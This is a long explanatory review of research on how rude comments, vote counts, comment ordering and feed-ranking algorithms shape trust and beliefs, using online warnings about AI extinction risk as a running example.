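Rude commenters often attack the person who made the claim. Researchers tested the effect of such attacks in a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses and methods recorded in advance. They showed 1,246 people in Germany two social media posts in which invented scientists shared interviews about their research. Half the participants saw two hostile comments under each post. One comment asked which fake university the scientist had graduated from, and another said that someone so ugly shouldn't be allowed to have an account. The other half saw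 no comments. In both groups, the researchers also varied whether the scientists had men's or women's names.

Trust in the scientists averaged 3.39 out of 5 with the hostile comments and 3.65 without them, a drop of about 0.3 standard deviations. Trust in scientists in general didn't change. Agreement with a claim attributed to one of the scientists, that rising carbon dioxide levels threaten human nutrition, averaged 3.35 with the hostile comments and 3.27 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

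The drop in trust was larger among people who saw scientists as an elite at odds with ordinary people. It was also larger among men (0.40 points) than women (0.16 points). The scientist's gender made no reliable difference to the size of the drop.

Insults could still damage a scientist's message when they appear right below it. In this experiment, the claim about carbon dioxide wasn't in the posts, and participants saw it only later in the questionnaire, away from the hostile comments. The experiment also compared hostile comments with no comments, so it can't show how much of the lost trust came from rudeness and how much from criticism. A polite comment doubting the scientist's qualifications might have reduced trust by a similar amount.

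Rude comments can make a publisher seem less credible even when they don't attack it. *"Toxic atmosphere effect"* reports two US experiments, with 520 and 1,056 participants, in which uncivil comment threads made people see a whole news outlet as less credible, even when the first several comments were polite. A channel that posts AI warnings could therefore lose some credibility because its viewers insult one another.

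### Would insults divide people over AI?

In some ways AI now resembles nuclear power more than it does nanotechnology in 2013. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which half of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, so many people already have a side to defend when a stranger insults them. Their estimates of the chance of extinction are much less settled, as the polls in the first section showed. A rude argument might lead viewers to judge this unfamiliar risk by their general feelings about AI. Someone who resents AI-generated art might become more worried about extinction, and someone who enjoys chatbots might become less worried, without either of them learning anything about the danger.

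That is a guess based on the nanosilver result, and it may not hold for a video warning of extinction. The nanosilver post was balanced, so both camps could find something to agree with, while the video takes one side. Viewers who like AI may have rejected it before they reach the comments, so rudeness may do less to push them further. There is stronger evidence that personal attacks would make viewers trust the engineer less, which could happen without changing how likely they think extinction is.

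Researchers testing whether rude comments make AI seem riskier need to ask viewers for their opinions of AI before showing them the comments, because opposite shifts among supporters and opponents could cancel out in the average.

How much rudeness people see also depends heavily on where they read about AI. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to label posts from 25 Reddit communities between November 2022 and June 2026. They counted a post as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion. Strong criticism of AI didn't count unless it was also rude. The share of toxic posts was 30.0% in communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, compared with 4.4% in general AI communities.

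The targets of toxic posts also differed. In pro-AI communities, 67.2% of toxic posts attacked people who opposed AI, and in anti-AI communities, 46.5% attacked people who supported it. In general communities, 67.5% attacked AI systems and companies. The nanosilver comments insulted people for their opinions, so they more closely resemble the toxic posts in the partisan communities.

These figures cover posts, not the replies below them, and much of the arguing is about AI-generated art rather than extinction. But they suggest that the people who see the most insults about AI have already joined a community to argue about it. Their opinions may be too firm for a few more insults to change. A casual reader in a general AI community sees far fewer insults.

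## How votes, view counts and comment order influence later readers

The experiments in the last two sections showed everyone in a group the same few chosen comments. On a real platform, software and earlier readers decide which comments a person sees. If the engineer's video has 3,000 comments and a viewer reads five, the order of the comments can matter more than the overall balance of opinion. Viewers also see signs of popularity, such as vote and view counts, which may influence them regardless of what the comments say.

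### How platforms order comments

YouTube's "Top comments" view shows the comments YouTube expects viewers to value and interact with. YouTube's *Learn about comments that aren’t showing or have been removed* lists signals such as the comment's text, the commenter's name and avatar, the video and the viewer. Since the viewer is one of the signals, two people may see different comments at the top of the same video. The list doesn't include likes, replies or a comment's age, but it gives only examples, so any of these may count too.

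Viewers on the web can switch comments to "Newest first," according to YouTube's *View, organize, or delete comments*. Channel owners can set the comment order for a video, according to YouTube's *Choose comment settings*. They can also remove comments or block any that contain certain words. Admiring comments under a video warning about AI may therefore reflect the owner's choices more than the viewers' opinions.

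Reddit relies more openly on votes. In a statement that Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, published, Reddit wrote that up-votes make content more visible and down-votes make it less visible. According to *What Is Reddit?*, comments with the highest score (up-votes minus down-votes) come first by default. Readers can also sort by "new" or by "controversial," which favors comments with many votes of both kinds.

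*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) describes a different default, called "best," which ranks comments by their ratio of up-votes to down-votes. A comment with 300 up-votes and 200 down-votes has a score of 100, and one with 60 up-votes and 5 down-votes has a score of 55. The first comment ranks higher by score but lower by ratio. A comment that divides readers, such as a blunt prediction that AI will kill everyone, would therefore probably do better when comments are sorted by score.

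Reddit also ranks each comment only against others at the same level of the thread, so a rebuttal can earn more votes than the comment it answers and still appear below it. When Glenski and Weninger collected their data, Reddit displayed only the top 200 comments unless a reader asked for more.

According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system*, Facebook may show the viewer's own comments, friends' comments and the author's comments first. The system then scores the rest on signals that include relevance to the post and popularity among all viewers.

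### Who comments and who votes

Donati and Song's Facebook figures suggest that people who read comments far outnumber the roughly 1% of users who write them. YouTube and Reddit don't report in these descriptions how many viewers read comments.

A later experiment on a site similar to Reddit recorded how much a group of active users wrote and read. Over 89 weeks, 3,725 people wrote nearly 350,000 comments, or about one each per week. The data cover roughly 6,400 viewers and 12.6 million pairings of a viewer with a comment, or about 2,000 comments per viewer. Because these people used the site regularly, they probably read more comments than the average YouTube viewer.

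Most of the comments in Glenski and Weninger's sample never received a vote. When a ranking depends on votes and most comments have none, the first vote could greatly change a comment's position.

### What happened when researchers added votes at random

A popular comment may have done well because early votes attracted more votes, or because readers liked it. To separate the two explanations, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, added votes at random to comments on a news-sharing site. Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep* reports that of 101,281 comments posted over five months, 4,049 received an up-vote as soon as they appeared, 1,942 received a down-vote, and the rest received no added vote. Users then cast 308,515 votes without knowing about the experiment.

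The next viewer was 32% more likely to up-vote a comment that had received a planted up-vote. That is a relative increase, so if 5 in 100 viewers would normally up-vote a comment, between 6 and 7 would do so after a planted up-vote. The advantage accumulated, and these comments finished with scores 25% higher on average. The site listed comments by time, according to Glenski and Weninger, so the planted vote didn't move a comment up the page, and people were apparently responding to the score itself.

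Planted down-votes had no clear effect on final scores because some users followed them while others corrected them with up-votes, and the two responses cancelled out (Taylor, 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*). Duncan Watts, who studies social influence, told MIT News that this would make more sense if the site's users were generally positive. A lone down-vote looks like a mistake on a friendly site, but it may look normal under a heated AI video, where fewer people may bother to correct it.

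Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014, adding votes to posts and comments. They checked the scores four days later and got nearly the opposite result for comments.

| Material that received the vote | Change after an up-vote | Change after a down-vote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments, Muchnik and colleagues | +25% | No clear change |
| Comments, Glenski and Weninger | No reliable change in the average | −37.4% |
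| Posts, Glenski and Weninger | +11.0% | −5.2% |

Reddit's ranking could explain the fall. In a long thread, one down-vote may push a new comment out of the 200 that readers see, and readers who never see the comment can't offset the down-vote. Votes cast at least half an hour after the comment also tended to have weaker effects, which fits the idea that early visibility matters.

But the three groups of comments in the Reddit data are suspiciously unequal. The program should have assigned the same number of comments to each group, but 35,704 got an up-vote, 31,830 got a down-vote and 28,952 got neither. Chance would almost never produce gaps that large. The paper also gives two totals for the comment experiment, 128,316 and 96,486. Some comments may have dropped out of the data, and if the planted votes affected which ones, the groups are no longer comparable. The three groups of posts were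 almost equal in size, so the results for posts are more trustworthy.

An early up-vote therefore probably helps comments on some topics but not others. In the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, comments on politics, business, and culture and society benefited, while those on economics, IT, general news and "fun" did not. A discussion of AI risk could fit under politics, business or IT.

The evidence on down-votes is more contradictory. *Analysing the Unequal Effects of Positive and Negative Information*, a study of a Taiwanese bulletin board, found that disapproving comments influenced later users more than approving ones did. It didn't assign comments at random, though, and people who arrive at about the same time may disapprove for the same reasons.

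### Song downloads in eight separate worlds

Planted-vote experiments show the effect on the average comment, but not how differently the same comment might have done if other people had arrived first. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this by running the same competition several times.

The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it and download it. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. They divided this second group into eight "worlds," and people saw only the download counts from their own world. Every song began with zero downloads.

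In all eight worlds, popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less so when people could see the counts. The most popular songs also differed from world to world, even though the songs available and the kinds of people were the same. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could end up almost anywhere in the rankings.

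The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, they showed the songs in a grid in random order, so the download counts were the only clue to popularity. The second time, they listed the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, and both the inequality and the unpredictability increased. The column is more like a comment section, where popular items also get the best positions. Part of the increase could have come from the layout change, since people may look through a column differently from a grid.

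An early lead in popularity may not last. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* distinguishes cases where popularity keeps reinforcing itself from cases where it eventually returns to match quality, whatever the starting point. If most people watch a video in its first few days, they may see the comments before this correction happens.

Download counts are also the best available evidence on view counts, since both record how many people chose something but not whether they agreed with it. In another experiment, described by Glenski and Weninger, Hanson and Putler randomly raised the download counts of software and found that people were more likely to download the programs with the largest increases. A high view count probably brings more viewers to an AI warning in the same way. The experiment doesn't show whether those viewers would find the warning more believable,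 and some may have come to laugh at it.

### Hiding commenters' names

Readers also see who wrote a comment. Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters in *Identity effects in social media*, the experiment with 350,000 comments mentioned earlier. For each viewer and comment, they randomly decided whether to show the commenter's username. Three of the same researchers had used a similar method in an earlier working paper. Taylor (2014) explained in *New Working Paper* that, for each comment, a random 5% of viewers couldn't see who wrote it.

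When names were visible, people voted faster and relied more on the commenter's reputation, meaning the votes that person had earned. Commenters with good reputations gained up-votes and those with poor reputations lost them. People were also more likely to up-vote someone who had up-voted them before.

The most quoted result is that names accounted for 28% to 61% of the variation in voting associated with commenters' output, reputation and past exchanges of votes. MIT Sloan's press release (2022) turned this into the much larger claim that names explained over half of the variation in people's decisions to vote up or down. *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media* (Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit, 2024) reanalyzed the data, and its figures show why that claim is wrong.

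For up-votes, the link between a commenter's reputation and the votes they received had a strength of 0.424 when names were hidden, and showing names added 0.163. The published 28% is 0.163 divided by the total, 0.587. Nearly three-quarters of the link was therefore present even when viewers couldn't see who had written the comment, presumably because well-regarded commenters tend to write comments that people like. The 61% for down-votes was calculated the same way, but the full statistical model behind it, which included much more than names, explained only about 4% of the variation in down-votes.

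One of the percentages, 38%, is hard to interpret because the calculation ignores the opposite signs of the two numbers behind it. With names hidden, people who commented more got fewer up-votes, and showing names removed more than half of that disadvantage.

Chand and colleagues got similar results when they ran the original code on the original data. They reported a range of 15% to 60%, but the 15% is for replies, which the original range left out. For votes alone, their range was 26% to 60%. The main finding still holds, though it is more modest than the press release suggested. Names affect how people vote and strengthen the advantage of commenters who are already popular.

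Taylor and colleagues also tested a remedy in simulations. They found that a platform could improve the quality of what it shows by hiding the names on some comments, collecting votes on those comments and using the votes in its ranking.

### When copying hides what people know

In an information cascade, people copy the choices others made before them and stop using their own information. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a well-known model of this in 1992. A simple version shows how sensible people can end up agreeing on something false.

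Suppose a post claims that a company's AI system tried to escape during a test. The claim is equally likely to be true or false. Readers arrive one at a time and publicly endorse or reject it. Each reader has a private signal, such as something they have read about the company, that is right with probability 0.7. They can see earlier readers' choices but not their reasons. If the evidence is tied, they follow their own signal.

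1. The first reader has nothing else to go on and follows their signal.
2. The second reader can work out the first reader's signal from that choice. If the second reader's signal agrees, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is tied and they follow their own signal.
3. If the first two readers made the same choice, the third copies them. Even a contrary signal would leave the evidence at two to one.
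4. The fourth reader knows that the third would have copied whatever their signal was, so the third choice adds no information. The fourth reader copies too, and so does everyone after that.

The first two readers are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. They disagree with probability 0.42, in which case their choices cancel out and the third reader is in the same position as the first. If W is the probability that a wrong cascade eventually forms, then W = 0.09 + 0.42W, so W = 0.09/0.58, or about 16%. The chance that no cascade has started after ten readers is less than 2%.

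Copying makes sense for each person, because the cascade is right about 84% of the time and their own signal only 70%. But copying makes the group's judgment less accurate. If 101 readers chose without seeing anyone else's choice, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time. In a cascade, 1,000 endorsements may contain no more information than the first two, which also makes the cascade fragile. A reader whose own information is right more than about 84% of the time should ignore the crowd, and others may follow if they know how good that information is.

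Real votes don't fit the model exactly. In the model, the second reader always follows their own signal, so a single planted vote could never change the next one, but Muchnik and colleagues found that it did. Perhaps many readers have only a weak opinion of a comment, and one vote is enough to sway them. The model also doesn't account for the people who up-voted a comment because someone had voted it down. Salganik and colleagues described their results as "reminiscent of (but not identical to)" information cascades.

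Comment sections also differ from the model in that people can explain their views, which should help readers. A commenter can say that they read the test report and found no escape attempt, which a like could not convey. Mistakes may therefore be easier to correct in a comment thread than in a like count.

### When repetition makes a claim seem likely

In an availability cascade, a belief spreads through repetition. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the idea in a 1999 article about risk regulation. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. When people talk about a danger, it comes to mind more easily and seems more plausible, so more people talk about it. Kuran and Sunstein argued that social pressure adds to this, because some people repeat a popular view,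 or keep quiet about their doubts, to protect their reputations.

Information cascades and availability cascades can happen together, and Kuran and Sunstein treated copying as one driver of availability cascades. Hiding a platform's like counts should weaken an information cascade, in which people endorse an AI warning because thousands of others have. It would do little against an availability cascade, in which people find the warning plausible because they have seen it, say, 20 times in a month. Mocking replies count as choices against the warning in an information cascade, but in an availability cascade they may help it by bringing the subject up again.

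Repetition could strongly affect beliefs about AI risk, since few people name AI as a cause of extinction unless a pollster mentions it first. The resignation post that went viral in September 2026 could have started either kind of cascade.

True claims can spread through either kind of cascade. In the model above, correct cascades are more than five times as common as incorrect ones, and repetition can draw attention to a real danger that officials have neglected. Dismissive claims, such as the idea that worries about AI are just marketing, can also spread in both ways. A cascade shows only that a claim's popularity is poor evidence of its truth, so people still need to check the claim itself.

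### From votes to beliefs about danger

The vote, song and username experiments did not measure what people believed about a risk. Someone may up-vote a comment because it is funny, and downloading a bad song has almost no consequences. A person deciding whether AI could kill their children has more reason to think it over, but may also have less to go on, because they can't check the risk directly the way they can listen to a song. It's hard to say which of these two differences matters more.

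The closest evidence, from the earlier experiments on supportive and critical comments, is mixed. In Naab and colleagues' study, likes made an accusation of bias more damaging, but for parents reading about violent video games, ratings mostly affected what they thought other people believed. A comment's like count may therefore change what viewers think others believe about an AI warning more easily than it changes their own estimate of the danger.

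Readers may also discount counts they think someone has manipulated. Sinan Aral, one of the researchers behind the vote experiment, warned that political operatives and marketers could profit from creating a false appearance of popularity. Viewers who suspect that an AI company or a campaign group has bought likes could ignore the count, or even trust the message less. But people may misjudge how much counts affect them. Glenski and Weninger cite a survey in which Reddit users said that other people's votes had little influence on their own.

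## How feed ranking selects posts and whether it changes opinions

The comments under the engineer's video can only influence people whose feeds include the video. Large platforms mostly fill feeds by predicting how each user will react to each post. This ranking could change what people see without changing what they think, so the two effects need separate evidence. There is much more evidence about the effect on what people see.

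### How a platform scores a post

A typical system ranks posts in four steps:

1. The software gathers candidates, which include recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts from strangers that the user might like.
2. For each candidate, a model estimates the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, share it and so on.
3. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that the platform has chosen for that action, and adds up the results.
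4. It sorts the candidates by score and shows the user those at the top.

The score is therefore

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each p is the predicted probability of an action and each w is that action's weight. Actions that suggest annoyance, such as reporting a post, have negative weights.

Suppose a platform counts only likes and replies, and gives each like a weight of 1 and each reply a weight of 10. It has two videos about AI risk to rank for the same user.

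| Video | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm explainer | 5% | 0.2% | 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 |
| Alarming clip | 4% | 1% | 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14 |

The alarming clip scores twice as high and ranks first, even though the user is less likely to like it. It would still rank first if the weight on replies were far below 10, as long as a reply counted more than 1.25 times as much as a like.

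The probabilities are specific to each user, so the order can differ between users. Someone who never replies would see the explainer first, with a score of 0.05 against 0.04.

### What X, YouTube and TikTok disclose

X discloses the most about how it ranks posts. It explained in a May 2026 description of its code that the "For You" feed combines posts from accounts the user follows and accounts they don't, and that one model predicts engagement with both. Each post's final score is a weighted combination of those predictions, as in the example. X released the working weights on August 13, 2026, according to Antipov's (2026) *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like").

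*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of X's August code, describes a system that gathers a few thousand posts, predicts about 60 actions for each, selects 50 posts and shows 35. X keeps changing the weights, and Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* lists many of them as of early December. Both writers used AI to help read the code, so some details may be wrong.

| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 | Weight in early December 2026 |
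|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply to most posts | 5 | Not listed |
| Reply to an original post when the two users follow each other | 20 | 20 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

In August, X weighted a reply 10 times as heavily as a like, the same ratio as in the example. If the ordinary reply weight was still 5 in December, the ratio had fallen to about 7 to 1. Replies counted for much more in 2023. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from the New York University research center CSMaP, quoted weights from that year that made a reply worth 27 retweets and a like worth half a retweet, so one reply counted as much as 54 likes.

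Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that one viewer will take an action, not a count of the people who have already taken it. People often miss this, and Antipov's headline makes it sound as if one copied link does as much for a post as 40 likes. Rare actions also need large weights to affect the score noticeably. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of copying its link, the like adds 0.05 to the August score and the link adds only 0.02.

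With the December weights and a reply weight of 5, the alarming clip would still lead, 0.078 to 0.045, but other terms could reverse that. The lead would disappear if the probability of the user tapping "not interested" were 6 in 10,000 higher for the clip than for the explainer. Viewing time could matter even more. The August weight for each predicted second of viewing was 0.004, so an extra nine seconds on the explainer would have cancelled the clip's advantage under that month's weights. That calculation assumes the formula uses raw seconds, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns that the real contribution depends on how the model scales its predictions.

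X also adjusts scores after adding them up. In August, it multiplied the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75, which would make it harder for the engineer's warning to spread beyond existing followers. It also reduced the scores of repeated posts by the same author. In November, it added labels for posts that fish for replies, and Mick reports that predicted replies to a labeled post no longer count toward its rank. One of the switches that control this change isn't public, so the change may not be active yet. If it is, a clip that ends with "Tell me why I'm wrong" could lose most of its score.

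In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that predicted replies had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger. He said X then gave the reply prediction "a 15x boost" for friends' posts, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. In the published code, the boost adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, so replies to friends count four times as much, not 15 times. The claimed fall in ragebait still needs an outside check.

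Even published weights can't show why the model predicts that one person will reply to a post and another will ignore it. These predictions depend on the training data, which X hasn't released, as Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* pointed out.

YouTube and TikTok are harder to check because neither publishes a comparable list of current weights. YouTube has said it considers clicks, watch time, likes and viewer surveys. In December 2021, reporters described a TikTok system that predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment. Both platforms therefore seem to predict several actions, as in the example, but we can't tell whether the alarming clip would rank higher. If watch time counts most, a ten-minute explainer that holds viewers for four minutes could rank above a 30-second clip that starts an argument.

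### Whether ranking changes what people see

The strongest evidence that ranking changes feeds comes from audits, which compare the posts a platform selects with some alternative set. Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated the tweets from both sets, mixed in random order.

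The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), anxiety (0.23) and sadness (0.22). A random tweet from the ranked feed would be angrier than a random tweet from the other feed about 63% of the time. Political tweets in the ranked feed were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side. Participants felt worse about their political opponents after reading them, by 0.17 standard deviations.

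Users didn't say they preferred this selection of political tweets. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the collected tweets by how much each user said they valued them, anger and hostility fell, although the new order may have favored tweets the user already agreed with. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports no correlation, on the same platform, between the order of engagement-ranked feeds and that of feeds people had set up around their own values. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults also distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts an ideal feed would put first.

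For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues captured the first 100 posts in both the ranked and chronological versions of participants' X feeds in 2023. They found large differences between the two versions in whose posts appeared.

| Type of post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
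| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Average comments per post | 145 | 722 |

If posts about AI followed the same pattern, the ranked feed would have made a newspaper's report on the engineer's warning harder to find and an activist's clip about it easier to find. Conservative posts were also about 20% more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed, while liberal posts were about 3% more common.

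A later study suggests that arguments in the replies can push unwelcome posts into people's feeds. Epstein and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 US users of X in September and October 2024 and compared the posts with each user's stated values, such as tolerance or humility. The algorithm was more likely to boost posts that clashed with a user's values. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) attributes this to people engaging more with content they disagree with. 404 Media is more specific, quoting Epstein as saying that the mismatch appeared when people replied. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to have an outsized influence on the ranking.

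People who argue with posts about AI risk might therefore see more of the views they reject, whether they are skeptics replying to extinction warnings or people who fear extinction replying to skeptics. But the study was observational, so it can't show that replying caused the change, and it came before X's adjustment for friends' posts.

Audits of YouTube have produced more mixed results. Many looked for a "rabbit hole," in which recommendations lead viewers to ever more extreme videos. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023) reviews this work. One audit used 100,000 automated accounts and concluded that YouTube directed right-wing users to extreme videos. Another gave its automated accounts real people's viewing histories and found that when an account with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, its recommendations quickly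 stopped reflecting that history.

Manoel Ribeiro, who worked on the study of copied histories, said that someone who followed recommendations at random would probably watch less radical content than they typically do (Brown, 2024, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*). Other researchers found that people often reach extreme videos through their own subscriptions or links from other websites. If someone's YouTube homepage is full of predictions of AI doom, their own choices may therefore be much of the reason. YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019, so later audits can't show how the earlier system behaved.

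None of these audits measured how ranking treats warnings about AI. The Twitter results suggest that ranking would somewhat favor a frightening warning, but they average over every subject people tweeted about.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues also tested whether ranking changes opinions, in the most informative field experiment so far. YouGov recruited active US users of X in the summer of 2023, several months after Elon Musk bought the platform. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the two feeds X then offered, a ranked feed or a chronological feed of accounts they followed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

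Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% used the chronological feed. Random assignment switched ranking on for some, switched it off for others, and left the rest with the feed they already had, so the experiment could test the effects of both changes.

| Outcome | Change from switching ranking on | Change from switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
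| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

All the changes from switching ranking on were larger than chance would usually produce, but none of the changes from switching it off were. Across all the questions about policy and current events combined, switching ranking on moved opinions in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. This is a small effect, equivalent to about a 53% chance that a randomly chosen person who switched to the ranked feed would be more conservative on those questions than someone who stayed on the chronological feed.

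Switching ranking off had no effect, and sample size doesn't explain why. That comparison included 3,759 people, about three times the 1,206 in the comparison that switched ranking on, so it should have revealed an effect of the same size. Neither switch detectably changed which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side.

Gauthier and colleagues think new follows explain why switching ranking on and switching it off had different effects. Ranking showed people conservative activists, and some people followed them. Those follows remain when a user returns to the chronological feed, which shows posts from everyone the user follows. To check this explanation, the researchers examined what each person's chronological feed would contain at the end of the experiment. Among people who had started with chronological feeds, it would contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts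 for those who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed than for those who had not.

That is good evidence that ranking can have a lasting effect on a feed, but weaker evidence that changed opinions last, because nobody in the experiment switched ranking on and then off again. The researchers inferred persistence by comparing two sets of people, and people who deliberately choose a chronological feed may react differently from those who keep the default. The difference between the two sets remained after adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but an unrecorded one, such as a wish for control, could still contribute to it. The data on follows also covered only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed.

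The effects seemed to come mostly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to establish this. Democrats also saw more conservative posts after switching ranking on but barely changed their views. This suggests that posts change views only when people are at least somewhat open to their message.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, suggested that the shift may be a by-product of ranking by engagement. If so, ranking amplified conservative posts because they were popular on X in 2023, and the same system could push opinion in a different direction elsewhere. His explanation seems right, so we can't use the experiment to predict whether ranking would make people more or less worried about AI.

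### Why the Meta experiments found no effect

Before the X experiment, the best-known evidence suggested that ranking had little effect on opinions. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The switch substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of both platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on political attitudes or polarization.

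This is compatible with the X results because the Meta experiments only switched ranking off. Suppose ranking shows someone a persuasive activist in 2018. The person follows the activist, reads their posts for two years, and changes their mind about immigration. If researchers then switch that person to a chronological feed, it will still include the activist's posts. The person's opinions will probably stay the same, as will those of people who kept the ranked feed. The experiment would find no difference even though ranking had influenced both groups.

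Studies in which people leave a platform fit this explanation. People who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarized, according to research that Gauthier and colleagues cite. Leaving cuts people off from the accounts they follow as well as the ranking, so it can have effects that switching to a chronological feed doesn't.

But the results may differ for other reasons. Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 had different owners and users, and politics took up more of the conversation on X. People may also have had firmer opinions in the last weeks of a presidential campaign. The Meta experiments didn't test switching ranking on for people who had never used it. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* notes that Meta had to approve the changes those researchers could test.

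If ranking has already led people to follow accounts that predict an AI catastrophe, or accounts that mock those predictions, giving everyone a chronological feed may do little to change what they believe.

### Experiments that changed only some of the posts

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) tested the effect of one kind of post rather than a whole algorithm. The researchers built a browser extension that intercepted and reordered people's X feeds within seconds, without X's cooperation. A language model identified posts that combined several kinds of political hostility, such as contempt for the other party and support for undemocratic practices.

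The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. After three days with normal feeds, some participants saw fewer hostile posts and some saw more, while control groups kept their usual feeds. Participants rated how warmly they felt toward the other party from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer hostile posts raised that rating by 2.1 points, and seeing more lowered it by 2.5. The researchers compared these shifts with about three years of change in the US public's feelings. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

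One feed cut people's exposure to hostile posts by 91% and the other raised it by 23%, yet both moved feelings by about the same amount. Perhaps adding a few hostile posts affects feelings more than removing the same number. But the margins of error were wide, with plausible effects from 0.2 to about 4 or 5 degrees in each direction, so the true effects could be quite different in size.

While using X, people who saw less hostility rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more rated it about 5 points higher. Sadness changed in the same way. A survey after the experiment showed no significant difference in either emotion. A frightening AI video might similarly cause a burst of worry that would show up in a survey that afternoon but not the next week.

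Gauthier and colleagues found no change in feelings toward the other party over seven weeks, while Piccardi and colleagues found one after a single week of altered feeds. The X algorithm in the Gauthier study moved many kinds of posts, only some of which were likely to affect those feelings, whereas Piccardi's reranking experiment moved only the posts most likely to affect them. Claims about the influence of "the algorithm" therefore need care, since two rankings of the same posts can have different effects.

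Sources also differ on whether cleaner feeds reduce engagement. The preprint reported no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. According to The Decoder's account of the published version, people with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. If that is correct, a platform paid by advertisers has a reason to leave hostile posts where they are.

Video recommendations seem to have weaker effects, at least over one session. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a website that looked like YouTube. Participants watched a real video about a political issue, then chose each following video from a set of recommendations. One version of the recommendations mostly matched the last video's political slant, while another offered an equal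 mix of views. An earlier version of the study, which covered three of the experiments, used videos about gun control and the minimum wage.

The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched but had no detectable polarizing effect on their attitudes. Participants could still choose what to watch, so the experiment was closer to ordinary viewing than one that makes everyone watch the same film. But they watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the Computational Social Science Lab's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, and answered the final questions straight afterward. Liu and colleagues argue that people who claim algorithms polarize viewers now bear the burden of proof, but allow that the results could differ with longer exposure or in small vulnerable groups.

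The X experiment provides some of that evidence, because its participants used a ranked feed for weeks and could follow new accounts. It doesn't show that YouTube would have the same effect. People have almost no chance to build up subscriptions or see the same claim 20 times in a 23-minute session, so the YouTube-style experiments couldn't test whether either changes opinions.

### Would ranking change beliefs about AI risk?

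No published experiment appears to have measured whether feed ranking changes beliefs about AI risk. The political experiments offer a rough guide, but the effects on beliefs about AI risk could plausibly be larger or smaller.

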